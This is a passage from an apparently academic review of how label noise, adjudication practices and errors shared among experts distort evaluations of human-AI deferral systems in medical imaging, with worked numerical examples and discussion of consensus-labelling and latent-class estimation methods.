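The choice of which cases to review again can favour the model even if the adjudicators are impartial. Unlike the AI in the veterinary study, the one in Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues (2026), *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, had no vote on the reference label, but three senior radiologists discussed a case again if the AI disagreed with them. When all three had already agreed, this could only help the AI, because on a yes/no question the label either stayed the same or changed to the AI's answer. If the AI made the same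 mistake as the radiologists, they had no reason to look again. The AI still did worse than the other radiologists it was compared with, so the real gap may be wider than the reported one.

### Leaving out unresolved cases

Tudi and colleagues excluded cases on which the radiologists could not confidently agree, to keep the reference standard robust. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of a national screening programme, excluded from its main analysis most of the images that either the algorithm or the human grader had judged impossible to grade. Such exclusions make the remaining labels more trustworthy, but they remove cases that a deferral system exists to handle, such as photographs that the algorithm cannot grade and a person still needs to examine.

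Suppose a panel can't settle 100 of 1,000 cases. The expert and the model are each right on 92 percent of the other 900, but on the unresolved cases the expert is right 70 percent of the time and the model 50 percent. Deferring to the expert on these cases, the hardest tenth, would raise accuracy on them by 20 points. Researchers who exclude them would miss this gain, because the expert and the model would both score 92 percent.

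Researchers who don't know the true labels of those 100 cases can still report a range. The expert is right on 828 of the 900 settled cases, so their accuracy over all 1,000 must lie between 82.8 and 92.8 percent. This range is less impressive than a single figure of 92 percent, but a hospital can see from it how much the result depends on the cases the panel couldn't settle.

### How common these practices are

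Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined the evidence for 36 approved AI products that analyse eye images. Researchers had used 167 datasets to measure the products' diagnostic accuracy.

| People who labelled the dataset | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
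| Not specified | 54 | 32% |

Ong and colleagues describe how researchers settled disagreements but don't count how often they used each method. Many relied on discussion, a majority vote or repeated review until everyone agreed, while others asked a senior clinician to decide. Some studies with a single grader adjudicated only the cases where the AI and the grader disagreed. Most descriptions of the graders gave their profession, but many gave little detail about their experience beyond "trained" or "expert". For about a third of the datasets, a reader can't tell whether a second person checked the labels.

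## How wrong labels change when deferral appears to win

Some labels will still be wrong after a panel or an adjudicator has reviewed them. Their effect on a deferral system depends on which cases are mislabeled. Random errors make the gap between expert and model look smaller, while errors that the experts share can make the worse of the two look better.

### Errors unrelated to the expert and the model

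Suppose a share e of the reference labels for a yes/no question is wrong, and these errors have nothing to do with whether the expert or the model is right. If someone's accuracy is a and the label's is 1 − e, the formula from the panel example gives a score of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The expert's score and the model's score contain the same e, which disappears when we subtract one from the other. That leaves

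measured deferral advantage = (1 − 2e) × true deferral advantage

A true advantage of 10 points appears as 8 points if 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and as 4 points if 30 percent are wrong. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better of the two still scores higher. In the earlier example with three independent experts, the panel's vote was wrong on 10.4 percent of cases, so a true advantage of −2 points appeared as −1.6.

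Counting disputes gives the same result. When the expert and the model agree on a yes/no question, either both match the label or neither does, so a wrong label doesn't change the gap between their scores. When they disagree, exactly one matches, and a wrong label credits the wrong one. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 cases, and the expert is right on 150 of these. If a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, the expert loses credit for 15 of the 150 and gains credit for 5 of the model's 50. The count becomes 140 to 60, and the expert's measured advantage shrinks from 10 points to 8.

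With no fee for deferring, a system with enough data would still make the right choices. With a fee, it defers too rarely, because the fee stays the same while the measured advantage shrinks. It now defers only when

true deferral advantage > c / (1 − 2e)

where c is the fee. If the fee is 5 points and 30 percent of the labels are wrong, the expert must be 12.5 points better before the system defers. It would keep cases on which the expert is 10 points better, giving up 5 points after the fee.

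A smaller advantage is also harder to distinguish from chance. The number of disputes doesn't change, so the scores vary by chance about as much as before, and the system needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many cases to detect the same true advantage. With 30 percent of labels wrong (e = 0.3), it needs about six times as many. This is a serious problem for collections with real readers, which are often small.

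Wrong labels have less effect when a question has more than two possible labels, because a wrong answer often differs from a wrong label. If there are K possible labels, and wrong answers and wrong labels both spread evenly over the incorrect ones, the factor is 1 − eK/(K − 1). When 30 percent of questions are labeled wrongly, the factor is 0.67 with ten possible labels, compared with 0.4 with two.

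### Labels that are worse on some cases

The formula applies to a group of cases with a single error rate. Difficult cases tend to have more wrong labels, and may also be where an expert helps most. Suppose half the cases have perfect labels and the model is 5 points better than the expert on them. In the other half, 40 percent of the labels are wrong and the expert is 15 points better.

| | Clean half | Noisy half | All cases |
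|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| True deferral advantage | −5 points | +15 points | +5 points |
| Measured deferral advantage | −5 points | +3 points | −1 point |

In the noisy half, 1 − 2e is 0.2, so 15 points shrink to 3. The measured average is then (−5 + 3) / 2 = −1, although the true average is (−5 + 15) / 2 = +5. Applying the formula to the whole dataset, with its overall error rate of 20 percent, would wrongly predict +3. The measured average can have the wrong sign because it weights each case by 1 − 2e, and the cases that favour the expert have the smallest weights.

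A hospital that used these labels to choose either the expert or the model for every case would choose the model and lose 5 points of accuracy. A rejector that could distinguish the two halves would do better, because the labels correctly identify whether the expert or the model is more accurate within each half. But with a penalty of 4 points per deferral, the rejector would never defer, even though deferring in the noisy half would still gain 11 points after the penalty.

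Sometimes the rejector can't tell the groups apart because they differ in the true label. Suppose half the films show fluid around the lung (an effusion), and the reports miss 40 percent of these effusions but never report one that isn't there. A second radiologist is 15 points better than the model at recognising an effusion and 5 points worse at recognising that there is none. The numbers are the same as in the table, but the rejector would have to know which patients have an effusion to separate the two groups.

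Real labels can be lopsided in this way. When the retina specialists in Krause and colleagues' study discussed the grades they had voted for, most of the changes they made were to a more severe grade. If the agreed grades are closer to the truth, the votes erred mostly by missing disease.

For support devices on CheXpert, the radiologists' lead over Gemini 3 fell from 26 points on unanimous films to 5 points on films with a three-two split. If a share e of the labels on the split films is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the readers, even a perfect reader would match only 1 − e of the labels, and the measured lead would be the true lead multiplied by 1 − 2e. The radiologists matched 67 percent, so e is at most 0.33 and 1 − 2e is at least 0.34. The true lead on these films could therefore be up to about 15 points, but not 26. With only 50 split films the limit is rough, but it suggests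 that such errors explain at most part of the drop.

### Mistakes that all the experts make

Bary and colleagues give one reason to combine people with AI, which is that they tend to make uncorrelated errors, so each can catch the other's mistakes. But if the experts also write the labels and tend to make the same mistakes as one another, correct answers from a model that avoids those mistakes will be scored as errors.

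Suppose radiologists check 1,000 films for a collapsed lung. On 100 of them, a fold of skin looks like the lung's edge, and every radiologist wrongly reports a collapse. On the other 900, each radiologist is right 8/9 of the time, independently of the others, so each is right on 800 films overall, or 80 percent. A model, perhaps trained on labels confirmed by CT scans, is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of film, and its errors are independent of the radiologists'. The true deferral advantage is therefore 80 − 90, or −10 points.

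Three radiologists now vote on each label, and a fourth is held out. On the films with skin folds, the vote is always wrong. The fourth radiologist matches it on all 100, while the model matches it only on the 10 that it also gets wrong. On the other films, the vote is right with probability

(8/9)³ + 3 × (8/9)² × (1/9) = 0.966

The fourth radiologist matches the label there with probability 8/9 × 0.966 + 1/9 × 0.034 = 0.862, and the model matches it with probability 0.9 × 0.966 + 0.1 × 0.034 = 0.873.

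| Films | Number | Radiologist is right | Model is right | Radiologist matches the vote | Model matches the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin fold | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Other | 900 | 800 | 810 | 776 | 785 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 876 | 795 |

Measured against the labels, the radiologist scores 87.6 percent and the model 79.5, so the radiologist appears 8.1 points better despite being 10 points worse. On the ordinary films the comparison is nearly correct. On the films with skin folds every label is wrong, so e is 1 and the factor 1 − 2e is −1, which turns the model's 90-point lead into a 90-point deficit. The radiologist and the model disagree on 260 films. The model is right on 180 of them, but according to the labels the radiologist is right on 170 of the 260.

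What a rejector learns from such labels depends on whether it can recognise a skin fold. If it can't, it defers every film as long as the penalty for deferring is below 8.1 points. Its measured accuracy rises from 79.5 to 87.6 percent, while its real accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent. If it can recognise skin folds and there is no penalty, it learns to defer exactly the films on which the radiologist is always wrong. Its measured accuracy is then 88.5 percent, but its real accuracy is 81 percent.

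Neither holding the expert out of the panel nor enlarging the panel prevents this. With a very large panel, the vote would be right on every ordinary film but wrong on every skin fold, and the radiologist would appear 8 points better than the model. A less common shared mistake could also distort the comparison. If it affected only about 5 percent of films, and each radiologist were still right 80 percent of the time overall, the radiologist and the model would get about the same score, even though the model is actually 10 points more accurate.

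Keeping only films with unanimous labels increases the radiologist's false lead to 11.3 points, even though this filter usually improves label quality. It keeps all 100 films with skin folds but only about 633 of the other 900. On the films that remain, the radiologist scores 90.3 percent and the model 79.0.

### A model that copies the experts' mistakes

Unlike the model in that example, many medical models learn from labels that experts wrote. If the errors in those labels are scattered, so that most films of a given kind are labeled correctly, a model with enough data can learn the right answer for that kind and become more accurate than its labels. But if radiologists consistently label a skin fold as a collapsed lung, the model has no correct examples to learn from, and learning the labels better makes it repeat the mistake more consistently.

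Suppose the model has learned to mistake skin folds for collapsed lungs and is right 8/9 of the time on other films. The system can defer to a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of film. Three ordinary radiologists still set the labels by vote, and errors are otherwise independent. The numbers in the table then apply with the roles exchanged. Against the radiologists' labels, the model scores 87.6 percent and the specialist 79.5, so deferring appears to lose 8.1 points when it actually gains 10. A rejector that recognised skin folds would learn not to send those films to the specialist, who would get most of them right.

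If both the model and the available expert make the shared mistake, the deferral advantage stays correct, as it did with the joint errors in the adjudication example. But deferring can't correct the mistake, because both give the same wrong answer.

### Training on experts' labels alone

Most deferral methods assume that the correct labels are available for training. Ramgolam and colleagues, for example, represent each expert by a few past cases, each with the expert's answer and the correct one. But *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* notes that medical images may have no definitive label because nobody obtained a final pathology result. Researchers have therefore tried to train systems on several experts' conflicting labels.

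LECOMH, which Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans*, decides for each image whether the model should answer alone or with the help of one, two or three people. A small neural network then combines their answers with the model's. Training rewards the system for matching a consensus label and penalizes it for each person consulted. LECOMH never leaves a case entirely to people, so strictly speaking it doesn't defer.

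*Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) introduced LECODU, a system that can also set the model's answer aside and rely on one, two or three people. Both systems choose the people at random. The LECODU paper acknowledges that treating everyone as equally skilled is unrealistic.

*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2025), the newest of these methods, works with people who were absent from the training data. It sorts the training annotators into profiles by which classes they confuse, and trains a separate model for each profile to combine a person's answer with the image. A new person first labels a small set of images with known answers, and the system picks the profile that fits best. It then works with that person only if the model alone did better on those images. This matching step needs clean labels, although L2CU's training does not.

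All three methods obtain their consensus labels from CROWDLAB, a 2022 technique. As Pitawela and colleagues describe it, CROWDLAB takes a majority vote on each case and trains a classifier on the votes. It then combines the classifier's predictions with the individual labels, giving more weight to whichever seem more trustworthy. Like Dawid and Skene's much older method, it estimates trustworthiness without access to the right answers. LECOMH and LECODU use a classifier trained on one label per image, using techniques designed for unreliable labels. They then discard images whose consensus label has a quality score of 0.5 or less.

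The classifier can make the consensus much more accurate than a majority vote, because it learns from similar images as well as from the few labels on one image. On CIFAR-10N, which adds three human labels to each CIFAR-10 training image, Zhang and colleagues found that the majority vote was right 91 percent of the time and CROWDLAB's consensus 98 percent. When they simulated annotators who were wrong half the time, the majority vote was right 69 percent of the time and the consensus 98 percent. Most of the improvement with simulated annotators came from the special training. On test images with the same amount of noise, CROWDLAB with an ordinary classifier was right 62.0 percent of the time, slightly less than the majority vote's 62.6 percent.

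### Results and the labels behind them

The table gives LECOMH's accuracy when the model answered about half the images alone. "One person" is the average accuracy of a single annotator, and the vote uses three annotators.

| Test | One person | Model alone | Vote of three | LECOMH | Source of the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 95.1% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% | Original dataset |
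| CIFAR-10, simulated people wrong 20% of the time | 79.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.8% | Original dataset |
| CIFAR-10, simulated people wrong 50% of the time | 49.3% | 95.9% | 62.6% | 96.1% | Original dataset |
| Chaoyang, colon tissue | 92.5% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | Pathologists' votes |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 88.2% | 86.7% | 94.1% | 94.6% | Readers' votes |
| Chest X-rays, nodule or mass | 89.6% | 87.4% | 94.1% | 94.2% | Readers' votes |

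CIFAR-10H is the most informative test, because real people gave the answers and the reference labels came from elsewhere. On it, LECOMH beat both the model alone and the vote of three people, although it had learned only from consensus labels. The method also coped with much scattered error from simulated annotators, but their answers started from the original labels. When these annotators were wrong half the time, consulting them added almost nothing to the model's accuracy.

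The medical results are less convincing as evidence of accuracy, because the test labels come from readers' opinions. LECOMH matched the vote of all three pathologists on Chaoyang, and on the X-rays it was at most half a point ahead of the readers' vote. LECOMH saves expert time because it doesn't need three readings of every image, but these tests can't show whether it corrects mistakes that the readers share. The paper describes the medical test labels as majority votes, but the vote of three readers scores below 100 percent, so the labels must differ from that vote on some images.

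Zhang and colleagues tested LECODU on CIFAR-10H, on simulated annotators with four error rates, and on Chaoyang. The test labels came from the same kinds of sources as for LECOMH. LECODU generally beat the other methods when they used the same number of human labels, although it roughly matched LECOMH when the annotators were wrong half the time. It did best with between 2,000 and 4,000 human labels per 10,000 images, so consulting more people didn't always help. In Pitawela and colleagues' later comparison, LECODU scored 98.9 percent on CIFAR-10H and 99.0 percent on Chaoyang, and LECOMH scored 98.8 percent on both.

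Choosing people at random can be a disadvantage. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* averaged accuracy over different levels of automation. LECODU scored 85.7 percent with the three Chaoyang pathologists, a deferral method that chooses among experts scored 87.9, and the paper's own method scored 88.9. The paper's method learned to pick the pathologist who matches the majority vote on 99 percent of images. That is sensible if the vote is right, but if one pathologist recognised a mistake that the other two made, the system would learn to avoid that pathologist.

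L2CU raised the average accuracy of the people it worked with from 94.0 to 99.3 percent on CIFAR-10H, from 83.6 to 98.9 percent on CIFAR-10N, and from 66.2 to 87.8 percent on Fashion-MNIST-H, a set of small pictures of clothing. Every person improved. But L2CU accepts only people who did worse than its model on the images with known answers, so replacing their answers with the model's would have improved most of them too. On CIFAR-10H, the model alone was right about 97.1 percent of the time, so combining its answers with people's added about 2 points to the model's own accuracy.

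Pitawela and colleagues also simulated the test users' answers from how often each person confused one class with another, as Bary and colleagues did for CIFAR-10's training images. This removes most of the overlap between human and model errors, because a simulated person is as likely to mislabel a clear picture of a cat as a blurred one. On CIFAR-10H, the simulated users were wrong 6.0 percent of the time and the model 2.9 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.17 percent of images; the reported figure is 0.22 percent. Real people and models may share more mistakes, because some pictures are hard for both.

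For Chaoyang, L2CU uses the original test set, which contains only images that all three pathologists labeled the same way. Their shared label is the ground truth, so the real pathologists would score 100 percent, and any mistake all three made counts as correct. The two simulated pathologists whom L2CU accepted averaged 85.8 percent. Working with L2CU raised this to 98.8 percent, but the mistakes it corrected came from the simulation, and the real pathologists hadn't made them on those images.

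### Which failures better consensus labels can repair

Consensus training works best on scattered errors. If the labels for a ten-class problem improve from 69 to 98 percent correct and the remaining errors are scattered evenly, the factor that multiplies the deferral advantage rises from 0.66 to 0.98, so the advantage shrinks much less. A system with a deferral fee would then defer almost as often as it should.

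Uneven errors are harder to repair because the labels have to improve where they are worst. In the earlier example with a clean half and a noisy half, the measured average becomes positive once fewer than a third of the noisy half's labels are wrong. CROWDLAB could reduce the errors that far if its classifier had learned to classify those cases accurately, but the cases that are hard for people may also be hard for a classifier.

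Discarding images with doubtful consensus labels can also bias the comparison. If discarding removed half the noisy cases at random and all the labels on the rest were corrected, the measured average would be +1.7 points instead of the true +5, because the expert is better on the dropped cases.

If all the experts make the same mistake, none of these methods can repair it from the labels alone. On the films with skin folds, the majority vote is wrong, the classifier learns the wrong answer, and CROWDLAB combines the two. Because they agree, the resulting label is likely to get a high quality score, so the filter would keep it. Zhang and colleagues explain that techniques for unreliable labels often rely on a model fitting correct labels more easily than wrong ones. A consistent mistake on a recognisable kind of film is also easy to fit, so those techniques would miss it too.

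A model that copies the experts benefits in the same way. Its predictions help form the consensus label, and training then scores both the model and the experts against that label. Similarly, the AI's predictions in the veterinary study were part of its own ground truth. Colleagues would outvote the specialist who recognises skin folds, and the classifier's prediction would also contradict the specialist's label.

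L2CU's profiles wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they record how people differ from the consensus, and on these films an ordinary radiologist doesn't differ from it. Its set of images with known answers could help if the answers came from a source other than those experts. On 200 such films, we would expect the ordinary radiologist to be right on 160 and an independent model on 180, usually a large enough gap to show which was better. But L2CU uses these images only to choose a profile and decide whether to accept a person, not to correct the training labels, so the combined system could still report a collapsed lung whenever a film showed a skin fold.

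## Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

If nobody outside the group of experts can supply the answers, the only evidence of anyone's accuracy is who agrees with whom. Under strong assumptions, this is enough to estimate how often each expert is right, and even to remove the advantage Anna gained by voting on her own labels. But the estimates can be badly wrong if experts make the same mistakes.

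### Three raters and no answers

Suppose three raters answer the same yes/no questions. Assume that each is right equally often whichever answer is correct, and that their errors are conditionally independent, so that on cases with the same true label, one rater's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. As in the panel example, two raters with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree at a rate of A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

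2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Each bracket is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Multiplying the two equations that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If two experts are each right 80 percent of the time and a model is right 82 percent of the time, the experts agree with each other on 68 percent of cases and each agrees with the model on 69.2 percent. The three values of 2A − 1 are then 0.36, 0.384 and 0.384. The formula recovers all three accuracies from these values, without any true labels. For each expert, it gives 0.36 × 0.384 / 0.384 = 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, so the expert's accuracy is 80 percent. For the model, it gives 0.384² / 0.36 = 0.4096, whose square root is 0.64, so the model's accuracy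 is 82 percent.

The negative square roots fit equally well. They describe experts who are right 20 percent of the time and a model that is right 18 percent of the time, with every true answer reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that someone must therefore choose between the two solutions, for example by assuming that a particular annotator does better than chance. This assumption is usually safe for radiologists.

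The formula is useless if raters agree no more often than chance, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The researchers who judged proposals for TASTE agreed no more often than chance before Baig and colleagues filtered their preferences.

### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, allowed for more than two labels and for raters who are better at recognising some labels than others. They were working on patient records, where doctors may record different answers and the patient's true response is unavailable. Their method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the raters' error rates:

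1. Make a rough guess at the true label of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Work out how common each label is, and how often each rater gives label j when the true label is k.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for each case. The probability of label k is proportional to how common k is, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if k is true.
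4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. A case with a 70 percent chance of being an effusion now counts as 0.7 of an effusion in step 2.

For Anna's panel of three, with both answers equally common, the method starts from the majority vote, which gives each expert a score of 84 percent. In the next round, it counts the majority's answer on a split case as only 84 percent likely to be right, so an expert who sided with the majority gets only partial credit. The estimate falls to 81.1 percent, then 80.3, then 80.1, and settles at the true figure of 80.

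The method can also overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which label 1 is correct for 20 percent of cases. Two annotators choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. The first two often choose label 1 by mistake, on 40 and 30 percent of the cases where label 2 is correct. The third is more reliable, and wrongly chooses label 2 on only 10 percent of the cases where label 1 is correct. Multiplying the rates gives

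- label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- label 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

so label 1 has a probability of only 11 percent, despite winning the vote.

### Counting unknowns

An estimate like this is only useful if the error rates are identifiable, meaning that only one set of error rates could have produced the recorded answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew in 1979 when the error rates in Dawid and Skene's model were identifiable. Later researchers proved identifiability for special cases, and then for questions with several possible labels by analyzing the answers of three annotators at a time.

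Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, compared the number of unknowns with the number of free values in the data. Two yes/no tests can produce four combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data contain three free values. But there are five unknowns: how common the disease is, and a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test. The table extends their count to other designs. Two tests are "linked" if their errors are not independent, which adds one unknown for patients with the disease and one for those without it.

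| Design | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations, same error rates in both | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Three tests, one population, one pair linked | 7 | 9 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |
| Four tests, one population, every pair linked | 15 | 21 |

Hui and Walter solved this with the design in the second row, which requires that the disease be more common in one population than in the other and that the tests' errors be independent. They applied it to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the school district group and 71.7 percent of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of cases and the Tine 3.1 percent.

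Hui and Walter could check the last two figures, because the sanatorium study also gave both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux missed 3.0 percent of these patients and the Tine 3.3 percent. This is good evidence that the method worked here. It is a little surprising, because they thought independence reasonable for unrelated tests, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but these were both skin tests on the arm. If the two tests had often missed the same patients, the method would have counted many of those patients as healthy and underestimated both miss rates.

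A hospital group could treat a radiologist and a model as the two tests and two of its hospitals as the populations. But if one hospital sees more advanced disease, which is easier to spot, the error rates will differ between the hospitals, and there will be more unknowns than the data can determine. The radiologist's and the model's errors are also unlikely to be independent if the model learned from radiologists' reports.

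### Raters built to be independent

*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) shows how well these estimates can work with raters built to make separate errors. Corrada-Emmanuel trained neural networks to judge from US census survey records whether a person had a job. Each network learned from different people's records and different survey questions, which made their errors nearly independent. He then solved for the accuracy of three networks from their answers on 20,000 records. His published counts imply the following figures.

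| Network | True accuracy | Estimate from the pattern of answers | Agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |

The estimates are all within a point of the true accuracy, while the vote overstates the accuracy of the two weaker networks by about 9 points. A hospital can't create this kind of independence among its radiologists, who learned from similar textbooks and look at the same film.

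Corrada-Emmanuel also proposes a warning sign for correlated errors. The solution contains a square root, but if the errors on a test were exactly independent, the result would have to be a ratio of whole numbers. An irrational result therefore proves that the errors were not exactly independent. But small chance correlations in a sample are enough to produce one, so the warning doesn't distinguish harmless correlation from serious correlation. Some correlated raters also produce a rational result and so go undetected.

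### When experts share a mistake

In the skin-fold example, every radiologist misreads the 10 percent of films that show a fold. Each radiologist is right on 80 percent of all films, and a model with independent errors is right on 90 percent.

Two radiologists agree on all the films with folds and on 65/81 of the rest, or 82.2 percent overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 65/81). A radiologist and the model agree on 10 percent of the films with folds and 81.1 percent of the rest, or 74 percent overall. The value of 2A − 1 is 0.644 for the two radiologists and 0.48 for each radiologist with the model. The three-rater formula then gives an accuracy of 90.1 percent for the radiologists and 79.9 percent for the model, almost exactly the reverse of their true accuracies.

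Dawid and Skene's more flexible model has the same problem. Suppose half the films without a fold show a real collapse, so that 45 percent of all films do. The model can match the frequencies of all eight combinations of answers exactly with estimates that the radiologists are right 90.1 percent of the time, the classifier is right 79.6 percent of the time, and 58 percent of films show a collapsed lung. The perfect fit doesn't show that these estimates are correct, because the model has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven free numbers.

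If we add a second model that is also right on 90 percent of films, with errors independent of everyone else's, the two models agree on 82 percent of films. The three-rater formula gives different answers depending on which three raters we choose.

| Raters used | Estimate for radiologists | Estimate for models |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists and one model | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| One radiologist and two models | 80.0% | 90.0% |
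| True accuracy | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Using all four raters at least reveals a conflict with the assumption that all the errors are independent. Under that assumption, each radiologist would agree with each model on about 82 percent of films, not 74. The radiologists may share a mistake that the models avoid, or the reverse, and the agreement rates don't show which. Agreement alone can't distinguish shared error from shared knowledge, because two people agree whether they both recognise a skin fold or both misread it.

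Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated a similar situation in which two observers each missed 25 percent of diseased patients and a better observer missed 10 percent. When the two weaker observers' errors overlapped as much as possible and 5 percent of people had the disease, the standard method estimated on average that the weaker observers missed no one and that the better one missed 46 percent. When 40 percent of people had the disease, the estimates were less extreme, at about 17 percent for the weaker observers and 21 percent for the better one, but they still ranked the better observer last.

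Torrance‐Rynard and Walter (1997) found, however, that assuming independence often causes only a small bias. The bias can be larger when a disease is rare and the tests give many false positives, as in population screening. A small bias may be acceptable in a rough estimate of each expert's accuracy, but a deferral system relies on the difference between two accuracies, and a few points of bias can reverse the sign of that difference.

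### Looking for shared errors in the data

With four or more raters, the data provide more independent counts than a model with independent errors has parameters, so researchers can check how well the model fits. A common check compares the correlation between each pair of tests in the data with the correlation the model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this on simulated results from four tests. Only tests 1 and 2 had correlated errors, and only in diseased patients. The check flagged this pair 12 percent of the time, but it flagged tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, 65 percent of the time.

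This happens because the model tends to match whichever pair agrees most. In one setting, all four tests were 90 percent accurate, so any two with independent errors agreed on 82 percent of patients. The link raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87 percent. The model fit this higher agreement by overestimating the accuracy of both tests. It then predicted too little agreement between tests 3 and 4, so the misfit appeared there. The check found the right pair when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the linked tests, but a researcher without true labels wouldn't know whether they were.

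A researcher could instead add the links to the model, but each link adds unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that there may then be too little information for a unique estimate, as in the rows of the earlier table with more unknowns than free numbers. Okkaoglu and colleagues would ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones to link. For radiologists, that could mean knowing who trained together or which features of a film commonly mislead people.

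Other models let cases differ in difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one called GLAD, in which a rater of ability α is right on a case of easiness β with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). As β approaches zero, everyone's chance of being right approaches 50 percent. The model helps explain why experts' errors cluster on faint or blurred films. It doesn't fit cases such as a skin fold that looks clear to everyone but that everyone misreads in the same way.

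### Bounds on people and models

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) calculate bounds instead of exact accuracies, so they don't have to assume that errors are independent. They find an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, which is what they mean by "superhuman".

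The limit on people starts from the fact that two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least a₁ × a₂, and averaging over all pairs gives

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

The average includes each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. Two experts who are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68 percent of cases, so the limit is √((1 + 0.68) / 2) = 91.7 percent. Leaving out the self-pairs tightens the limit to √0.68 = 82.5 percent. Xu and colleagues call this second limit an approximate bound because it can be slightly too low when there are few annotators and they differ in skill.

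The lower bound on the model's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the reference label, usually a majority vote. This bound assumes that when the reference label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. Scoring the model against the true labels would then gain it more matches than it lost. On a yes/no question, the model must be right in more than half of the cases where the reference label is wrong.

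To test the assumptions, Xu and colleagues used a computer to generate images of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, so the right answers were known, and asked ten online workers which colour or shape was most common. For colours, a worker was right 83.6 percent of the time on average, and 85.0 percent when a given colleague was right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2 and 58.6 percent, so the assumption about people held in both tasks. When the workers' combined answer was wrong, both colour models were always right. In the same situation, a weak shape model was right 58 percent of the time and a stronger one 90 percent.

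They then applied the bounds to two older language benchmarks. The task in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is to classify a sentence as positive or negative, or to place it on a five-step scale. The task in SNLI is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models in the table date from 2020.

| Task | Upper bound for people | Approximate bound for people | Lower bound for best model |
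|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two classes | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% (StructBERT) |
| SST, five classes | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% (RoBERTa with Self-Explaining) |
| SNLI | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% (SemBERT) |

Xu and colleagues were 62 percent confident that StructBERT beat the average annotator and more than 99.9 percent confident that SemBERT did. These figures account for chance in the choice of test sentences but depend on the assumptions being true. The test with coloured shapes gives little support for those assumptions, because its models learned from generated images rather than from the workers' answers, and so could not pick up the workers' mistakes as language models trained on human-written labels can.

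### A model that copies the annotators

The earlier model that learned to misread skin folds from radiologists' labels is right on 80 percent of films but matches the radiologists' vote on 87.6 percent. Xu and colleagues' method would treat 87.6 percent as a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The method's assumption fails here because the model is right on only about 21 percent of the films where the vote is wrong.

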